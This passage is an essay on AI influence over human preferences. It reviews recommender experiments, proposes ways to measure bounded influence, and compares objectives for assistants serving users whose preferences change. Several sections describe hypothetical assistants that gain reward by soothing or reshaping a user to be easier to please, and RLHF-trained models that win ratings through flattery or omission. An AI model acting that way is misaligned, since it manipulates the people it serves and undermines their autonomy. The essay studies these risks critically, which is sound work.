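Research on online platforms does involve real people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an older experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. An experiment that large can detect tiny effects, so the shift could be too small to matter. The experiment also measured expressed emotion rather than beliefs, attitudes or preferences, and people may copy the tone of what they have just read without feeling differently an hour later.

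In another experiment that Kanwal and Tran describe, researchers randomly assigned some people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those who did followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This experiment comes closer to measuring influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, because it compares people who have the system with people who don't. However, the change in polarisation is a change in political attitudes, and it may not last once people return to Facebook. The experiment also tests the effect of Facebook as a whole, including friends' posts and news as well as the algorithm that ranks them.

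Kanwal and Tran cite research on recommender systems which found that users' consumption grew more alike over time, but users were no more satisfied overall. This could happen without any change in taste, as it did with sweet food in the Dutch trial. People who are shown the same few films may just watch those films. To find out whether their tastes had changed, researchers would have to offer everyone the same wide choice and see what they picked.

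Researchers have also simulated recommenders. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used the histories of simulated users to estimate the users' preferences and how those preferences change. In a simulation, a researcher can run the same user twice, once with the recommender and once without. But someone has to write the rule by which simulated users change, and the simulation can't show whether real people follow that rule. Carroll and colleagues say it remains an open question whether recommenders now in use have learned harmful long-term strategies.

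Kanwal and Tran cite a finding that access to generative AI improves individual creative work while making different people's work more alike. They take this as a sign that the tools are changing shared standards of quality. They may be right, but the finding is about what people produced. A writer could accept a suggested sentence because it saves time and still prefer her own style. A change in how readers and writers rate unassisted work, from before the tools arrived to some months after, would be better evidence that standards had changed.

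### Measuring influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much a system may change people's preferences and how fast, which they call bounded influence. Their proposal is theoretical, but it suggests a procedure that a developer could follow. The first step is to choose a baseline policy, written π₀, to compare with the system's policy π. The developer then estimates the person's expected preferences at each time t under both policies and measures the distance between them:

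Δ(t) = d(E[θt | π], E[θt | π₀])

Here E[θt | π] is the expected preference at time t under the system, and d is a distance measure that depends on how the developer represents preferences. The system must keep each Δ(t) at or below a limit δmax, and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period within a budget B.

In a hypothetical trial, a company randomly gives 1,000 people one of two coffee machines. The plain machine makes coffee without sugar and comes with a sugar bowl. The learning machine adds sugar whenever it predicts the person will want it. Each week everyone tastes two unlabelled cups, one sweet and one plain, and says which they prefer. The distance is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who prefer the sweet cup.

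| Week | Plain machine | Learning machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 1 | 59% | 61% | 2 points |
| 2 | 58% | 63% | 5 points |
| 3 | 57% | 66% | 9 points |
| 4 | 56% | 66% | 10 points |

If the company looked only at people with the learning machine, it would see a rise of 6 points and underestimate the machine's influence. The influence at week 4 is 10 points, because preference for sweet coffee was falling among people without the machine. With 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points, so only the last two gaps are clear evidence.

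The gaps add up to 26. With a budget of 30 and a weekly limit (δmax) of 8, the learning machine stays within the budget but breaks the limit in weeks 3 and 4. Kanwal and Tran intend δmax to restrict the speed of change, but it caps the size of the gap at any one time. A machine that moved people by 8 points overnight would satisfy it. To restrict speed, the company would have to limit how much the gap grows from one week to the next. In this example, it grows by at most 4 points a week.

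The sum has a different drawback, which is that it counts a lasting change again every week. A 5-point shift that persists for a year uses 260 points of budget, so a budget set for a month-long trial is of little use for a machine that people keep for years.

Averages can also hide influence on a minority. If a system raised the share who prefer sweet coffee by 30 points among a vulnerable 2% of people and left the rest alone, the overall share would rise by only 0.6 points. The model that Williams and colleagues trained was selective in this way. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions rather than averages, so it would count such a change, but it doesn't measure how large the change is. A developer would need to measure the gap separately for groups who seem likely to be vulnerable, and choose those groups before seeing the results.

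The company should also find out what kind of change it has caused. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, and propose a further rule that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. The company could ask everyone what they believe about sugar, correct any mistakes and repeat the tasting. If the gap then disappears, it came from beliefs, but if it remains, that suggests a change in liking.

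To test whether the change lasts, the company could give everyone the plain machine for the next two months and keep measuring. It should do this even if the gap in week 4 is small, because some effects may take time to appear. Asking people about their preferences every week might change those preferences too, but both groups answer the same questions, so most of this effect should cancel out.

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish the system's actions from the design around them, such as how it presents the options. The learning machine might change people's tastes through its predictions, or just because it adds sugar without being asked. To test this, a third group could get a machine that adds sugar to every cup by default and predicts nothing. If their tastes changed as much, the company should examine the default before attributing the change to learning.

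### Why the baseline is hard to choose

The plain machine isn't a neutral baseline. It makes people get up and reach for the sugar, which may lead some of them to take less and grow used to the less sweet taste. If the company instead used a machine that sweetened every cup as its baseline, the learning machine might appear to reduce people's liking for sugar. That result and the one measured against the plain machine would both be correct, because influence is always relative to a baseline.

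Doing nothing is even harder to define for a recommender. A news site has to show its users some articles, and any order it lists them in will favour some over others. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the inactive choice because a site that ranks articles by readers' votes would probably show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where a baseline is especially hard to define.

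The right comparison may also depend on the system's purpose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention is a suitable baseline in some settings, but that a teaching system might be better compared with a human tutor. A pupil who comes to love history differs greatly from one who had no lessons, but perhaps very little from one who had a good tutor. The comparison with a tutor is useful only if we already think the tutor's influence is acceptable.

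A baseline is harder to observe when use of the system is widespread. If most people in an office have the learning machine, those with the plain one will still drink their colleagues' sweet coffee and hear them praise it. The two groups will become more alike, and the trial will underestimate the machine's influence. The Facebook experiment has a similar limit, because people who left the platform still lived among people who used it. Randomly assigning whole offices or towns would help, though no trial can recreate a country in which nobody ever had the system.

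A developer can at least report results against several baselines. If people with the learning machine come to like sugar more than people with the plain machine, and also more than people whose machine asks them every morning, the finding doesn't depend much on the choice of baseline. If the results differ, the developer should say which baseline it used to set its limits, and why.

Even a perfectly measured baseline might not be worth preserving. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention is inadequate where addiction, discrimination or violence is already shaping people's preferences. Helping someone off that course might use all of the influence budget, while leaving her on it would use none. The coffee drinker who wants to give up sugar could ask the machine to put in a little less each week until she prefers her coffee without it. If this worked, her preferences would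 change much more than they would have without the machine, and the bounds would count the change she asked for the same as one she never wanted.

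## Deciding which preferences the system should serve

The coffee drinker who asks her machine for a little less sugar each week has told it what she wants, but Alice has given her assistant two conflicting requests. When she was worried about health problems, she asked it to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and now she wants it to order some. The assistant needs a rule for deciding which request to follow.

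### Eight ways to serve Alice

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, which they call objectives. They work through Alice's case only for an assistant that maximises her satisfaction, but we can extend it to all eight by inventing a few numbers. Suppose the assistant can do one of three things each week: encourage her to eat well and refuse to order anything unhealthy, soothe her worries and order fast food, or leave her to order for herself. Alice is either worried about her health or carefree, and her score for each week depends on which she is.

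| What the assistant does | Worried Alice's score | Carefree Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages her | 5 | −5 |
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Soothes her | −10 | 8 |

She starts out worried. If the assistant encourages her, she stays worried, and if it soothes her, she is carefree from the next week on. If it left her alone, her worry would fade after six months.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant does | How it fails |
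|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is each week | Soothes her, if it plans at least seven weeks ahead | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | Soothes her, even if it plans only one week ahead | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | Refuses fast food for good | She can never change her mind |
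| Natural shifts reward | Alice as she would have been each week without the assistant | Encourages her for six months, then soothes her | Encouragement has kept her worried, so it soothes her against her wishes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice as she is each week, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | Encourages her at first, then lets her worry fade on schedule and orders fast food | It may not help her keep her resolve, although she asked for that |
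| Myopic reward | Alice as she is this week, ignoring later weeks | Encourages her while she is worried and orders fast food once she is carefree | It drops her rule as soon as she is tempted |
| Privileged reward | One version of Alice, picked by the developer | Whatever that Alice wants | The developer may pick the wrong one |
| ParetoUD | Every Alice who could come about | Leaves her alone | It is often too cautious to be useful |

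### Current, initial and final selves

Current Alice is an obvious candidate for the assistant to serve, because she is the one who will eat the meal. But if the assistant plans over many weeks, it can gain by changing her first. With the scores above, seven weeks of encouragement earn 35 points, while seven weeks of soothing earn 38 (−10 in the first week and 8 in each of the other six). If it looks only one week ahead, it has no reason to soothe a worried Alice, but it gives up her rule as soon as she wants it to. She made the rule for those moments, so this assistant is little help with her diet.

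Final Alice can look back on everything that happened, and people often understand their wants better with hindsight. But the assistant helps determine who final Alice will be. Soothing her from the first week gets the higher score, because it produces a carefree Alice who gives it 8, while encouragement produces a worried Alice who gives it only 5. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, in which people judge a language model's answers after reading them. The model can then get better ratings by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

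The assistant cannot influence initial Alice, because nothing it does later can change what she wanted at the start. On one reading, developers serve the initial self whenever they fit a reward model once and then train a system against it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the developers train it on the preferences he has then, it will keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the reward model every few months may not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie as he was, he will give the same answers.

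### Acting only where every self agrees

ParetoUD compares each policy with doing nothing. If EUθ(π) is the expected total score of a policy π, as judged by the person in cognitive state θ, the policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) when

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inactive policy) for every θ she could reach

If several policies pass, the system must pick one that is Pareto efficient among them, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for every other self.

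Alice's assistant leaves her alone, because no other available policy passes. Encouraging her every week fails because carefree Alice scores it −5, and soothing her every week fails because worried Alice scores it −10. A mixture also fails, because worried Alice would accept one only if it had at least two weeks of encouragement for every week of soothing, and carefree Alice only if it had at most 1.6. If the assistant could find a healthy burger that worried Alice scored 1 and carefree Alice scored 2, it could order that.

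This rule's attraction is that no possible Alice is worse off, by her own standards, than if the assistant didn't exist. Each of the other seven objectives can leave some possible Alice worse off in this sense. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the rule, so in practice the rule would probably often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is conservative, but suggest that if a system can't do anything that every self would accept, its developers should reconsider whether to build it.

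The rule also gives a veto to selves who would exist only through manipulation. Alice asked for encouragement, but the rule forbids it because carefree Alice would object. In this example her worry would have faded anyway, so carefree Alice has some claim to a say. But the rule would also forbid encouragement if only soothing could make Alice carefree, and then it is hard to see why carefree Alice's objection should matter.

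### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues show that an assistant that serves only the initial self can do much harm to the later ones, even if it seems to have nothing to gain from changing them. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character also called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it.

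The best plan by initial Derek's scores is for the assistant to turn him into a poet and keep him one. The poet then scores every step of his new life −10 for as long as the assistant keeps encouraging him. However low we made that number, the plan would stay the same, because initial Derek's scores wouldn't change.

Some of the other objectives do no better. An assistant that maximises natural shifts reward also makes Derek a poet, because he would keep his ambition without the assistant. Under final reward, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop. Presumably he then goes back to admiring poets and approves of his life as one, even though he hated it at the time.

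The case for encouraging Derek would be much stronger if he were unhappy as a poet but still wanted to write. Someone might still defend the assistant because Derek accepted unhappiness in advance. People who nurse a dying parent accept it too, but they usually still want to be there while it hurts, whereas Derek has lost his ambition as well as his happiness since becoming a poet.

The scores may also leave out something that matters. Another of the paper's characters, Diana, is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. Her scores for nudges are the same as Bob's for conspiracy theories. When she is tired, she gives a nudge a score of −100, but after exercising she gives it 100, even for times when she is tired. Some people would find the nudges paternalistic, but many would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender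 to leave Bob alone. If they are right, any objective that uses only the scores and how they change must give the wrong answer for either Diana or Bob, because it treats the two cases alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as how each change came about.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and says they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

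The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour. He could have avoided this mistake by no longer wanting them, whether or not they were sweet. Elster would call that indifference an adaptive preference. It is harder to criticise than a false belief because no fact about the grapes would correct it.

If satisfaction were all that mattered, changing a want would be as good as satisfying it, and perhaps sometimes it is. Stoics and Buddhists knowingly try to rid themselves of wants that won't be satisfied. Elster calls this deliberate shaping of one's own wants "character planning". The coffee drinker does it when she teaches herself to like plain coffee, but the fox doesn't, because he stops wanting the grapes without noticing, through a drive he doesn't control.

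A Stoic and the fox in Aesop's fable could end up equally indifferent to grapes, but only the Stoic decided to become indifferent and can reconsider that decision. The fox's indifference might not last if he found out where it came from.

We could test for an adaptive preference by bringing the grapes within reach. If the fox wants them again, he had probably adapted. If he doesn't, the result is less clear, since someone deprived of something for decades may have permanently stopped wanting it. Some adaptive preferences also seem harmless. A singer who loses her voice may come to love teaching without having planned to. If she endorses her new preference on reflection, it seems wrong to dismiss it because of its origin. It is hard to say how much reflection to require, though, because a moment's thought is too little and full knowledge of every life she could have led is too much.

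### Whether the person directed the change

Elster's contrast suggests judging a change by how it happened. Ammann does this in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. She imagines two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends several weeks listening to it and going to concerts. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so anything wrong in the second case must lie in how the person acquired it.

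Her main criterion is how far the person directed the change, including whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it while it was happening. The concertgoer could have stayed at home on any evening, while the cult set out to undermine its members' ability to resist. On this account, legitimacy can come in degrees and doesn't depend on whether the new value is good.

She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that served initial Alice forever would break the second part of this rule. If Alice read about nutrition, thought it over and decided that an occasional burger was fine, the assistant would still refuse to order one.

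Some changes are good for people who can't direct them. A severely depressed patient may have little power to steer her own treatment, which may change what she cares about. She could agree to it beforehand, but she may not be able to foresee what she will be like afterwards. Other changes are worth making but can't safely be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thinks we would risk much worse outcomes without the criterion. This seems right for a company's product that talks to millions of people, few of whom could check what it was doing to them, but less convincing for a doctor treating a patient she knows well.

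### What a better-informed person would want

Another test is what the person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them, regardless of how the change happened. This test has some practical use. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that inaccurate popular theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

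Whether the test protects Alice depends on how the assistant soothes her. If it tells her that fast food is harmless, better information would bring back her worry, so her carefree preference would fail the test. But the assistant might make her care less about her health without altering her beliefs, perhaps by changing the subject whenever she mentions it. She would then know all the risks and not mind them, so her preference would pass.

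Philosophers have often set a very high standard for being informed. Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can put a real person into such a state and ask her. A system would have to guess her answer, and the guess would depend on its developers' view of what clear thinking leads to. Some relevant knowledge also comes only from experience, as Paul argues about parenthood, and the experience may change what the person wants.

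In a more practical version of the test, the system could correct one false belief at a time and check whether the preference changes. This would catch an assistant that lied about fast food, although it can't show what Alice would want if she knew everything.

### Approval before and after

Kanwal and Tran propose a condition they call reflective endorsement. When the person looks back at the end of some period, her dissatisfaction with what happened must not exceed a set limit. This alone wouldn't protect Alice, because carefree Alice looks back with pleasure. They therefore combine it with other conditions, including their limits on influence and their rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate.

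A stricter test would also require the earlier self's approval, so the person would have to approve of acquiring the new preference before the change and be glad afterwards that she had. Soothing Alice fails this test because she might well be horrified by it beforehand, and turning Derek into a poet fails because the poet hates the result. The test therefore gives the intuitive answer in both of the cases that cause trouble when only one self's approval is required.

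The formal model behind the eight objectives can't fully express this test. Its reward functions score what the system does, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these functions can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Tired Diana can give a nudge −100, but she can't record a second-order preference, such as wanting to become someone who welcomes nudges.

Earlier selves can also be wrong. A man raised to despise foreigners may be appalled to learn that in ten years he will have lost his prejudice and married one. If the change required his approval, he could block it because of the very prejudice he would otherwise lose. Both selves' answers also need to be stable enough to rely on, and even people judging who should get a kidney sometimes reversed their answers within days.

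### Opera, poverty and a video app

Three invented cases show how far these tests agree. Tom found opera dull but thought he might be missing something. He went every month for a year and now loves it. Rosa grew up poor and at fourteen wanted to be a nurse, but her family couldn't afford the training. At thirty she works as a cleaner and says she no longer wants to be a nurse. Mia had no interest in watches until a video app began showing her clips of people restoring them. She now watches the clips for two hours a night and has started collecting old watches.

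| Test | Tom's love of opera | Rosa's lack of interest in nursing | Mia's love of watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is not an unnoticed adjustment to limited options (Elster) | Passes | Fails | Passes, strictly speaking |
| The person directed the change and could have stopped it (Ammann) | Passes | Mostly fails | Partly passes |
| It would survive better information | Probably passes | Depends on whether she could now get the training | Probably passes |
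| The earlier and later selves both approve | Passes | Fails | Unclear |

Tom passes every test, though, like Callard's music student, he could approve in advance only of the attempt and a vague idea of the result.

The tests differ most in Rosa's case. If a grant would now cover her training and she hasn't heard of it, learning about it might revive her old ambition. But if no grant exists, more information would only confirm that she can't afford to train as a nurse. Her lack of interest then passes the informed-preference test, which treats her poverty as one more fact for her to take into account. Elster's objection still applies, because she stopped wanting to be a nurse when she couldn't become one.

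Suppose Rosa has a cousin who never thought of nursing because nobody she knew had ever trained for anything. She never wanted more, so her earlier and later selves may agree perfectly. Checking for both earlier and later approval is therefore least reliable for people whose deprivation began earliest. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship arguing that unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and how readily they speak up for themselves. By Elster's test, the cousin's preference is as doubtful as Rosa's.

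Elster's test may be too narrow for Mia's case. The app added something to her life, so her wants didn't shrink to fit her options, but she didn't plan the change any more than the fox did. Ammann considers a similar case, in which a recommender gives someone a passion for jazz, and finds the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The person didn't go looking for jazz, the company had financial reasons for showing it to him, and such apps can be compulsive, but nobody used the cult's methods on him.

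Mia could learn exactly how the app chose its clips and still love watches. She might also know that two hours a night is too much and be unable to stop, so a preference that survives better information may still be compulsive. It helps to consider her interest in watches separately from the time she spends on the app. If someone had described both to her beforehand, she might have been delighted by the interest but dismayed by the two hours. The app could keep recommending clips about watches while helping her spend less time on them.

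A system doesn't always have to settle such disagreements before it acts. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when a system is uncertain about someone's preferences, or those preferences conflict, it should favour actions that preserve the person's power to shape their own future. A job-search assistant could tell Rosa about a grant once and leave the decision to her. If it instead recorded that she wasn't interested in nursing and hid every training place from then on, it would help make her resignation permanent. The video app could offer Mia an easy way to reset her recommendations. Telling Rosa about the grant and offering Mia a reset don't require anyone to decide whether their preferences are legitimate, although designers would still have to choose which options are worth keeping open.

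### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's approach doesn't require us to sort changes into legitimate and illegitimate ones. *Choosing for changing selves* introduces the problem with big decisions, such as whether to emigrate or adopt a child. In the parenthood example, Pettigrew's method gave weights to a woman's present and future selves. It can also give weight to past selves, which matters for Alice because her past self made the rule.

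Suppose Alice's selves score three responses to her request for fast food out of 10.

| Response | Past Alice | Present Alice | Future Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Order it | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Order it, but only once a week | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If the three selves count equally, refusing averages 6.0, ordering 4.3 and the weekly compromise 6.3. If present Alice has 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the averages are 4.4, 5.8 and 6.2. The compromise scores highest both times. This is an advantage of weighting, because a rule that serves only one self gives the system no reason to look for a compromise.

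But the assistant can affect which future selves Alice has. Suppose past Alice scores soothing 0, present Alice scores it 6 and the carefree Alice it produces scores it 10. With equal weights for the three selves, soothing averages 5.3 and loses. If we instead count the next ten weeks as ten future selves, each with the same weight as past Alice and present Alice, refusing averages 81/12 and the compromise 82/12, both about 6.8. Soothing averages 106/12, or about 8.8, and wins because the assistant has produced ten future selves who favour it, and they outweigh the Alice who made the rule.

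A defender of weighting could fix the total weight of all future selves, however many there are. If they got a third of the weight, soothing would lose again. That protects Alice in this example, but it could give someone's preferences over the next forty years too little weight against her mood today. The defender could instead give less weight to selves that the system produced by means the person would have rejected. This seems a better answer to manipulation, but it requires a judgement about which means are acceptable, so weighting would need a test of legitimacy after all.

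### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop trying to match a system to a person's preferences, partly because it is unclear what matching means once those preferences change or conflict. They propose that each system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task. A general-purpose assistant such as Alice's would aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

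A good human assistant would probably remind Alice of her rule, ask whether she had really changed her mind, and order the food if she insisted. A dietitian might discuss it with her for longer, and a waiter would just bring the burger. None of them would secretly work on her worries to make her easier to please. A standard against manipulation can rule out such soothing without deciding which of Alice's selves counts. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

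Much depends on who defines the role. A company could claim that the role of a video app is to keep people watching, and by that standard the app has served Mia very well. Existing customs can define a role just as badly. In a town where nobody expects girls like Rosa to train for a profession, people might think well of a careers adviser who never mentioned nursing to her.

Requiring agreement is meant to prevent this, since Mia and Rosa, like the company and the town, would have a say in the standards. But Rosa's cousin, who never expected much, may ask for very little in a negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several ways of collecting people's judgements, including prioritarian methods, which give extra weight to those who are worst off. Extra weight wouldn't help the cousin if she used it to ask for what she already had. The negotiators would also need to show her what she could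 have before asking what she wants.

Role standards also leave some of Alice's problem unsolved, because a good assistant still has to judge whether she has changed her mind or is only tempted. It could make this easier by asking her, when she first makes the rule, what it should do if she later wants to drop it. She might choose a day's delay or a reminder of her reasons. She could still resent the delay when it came, but she would have chosen it herself.
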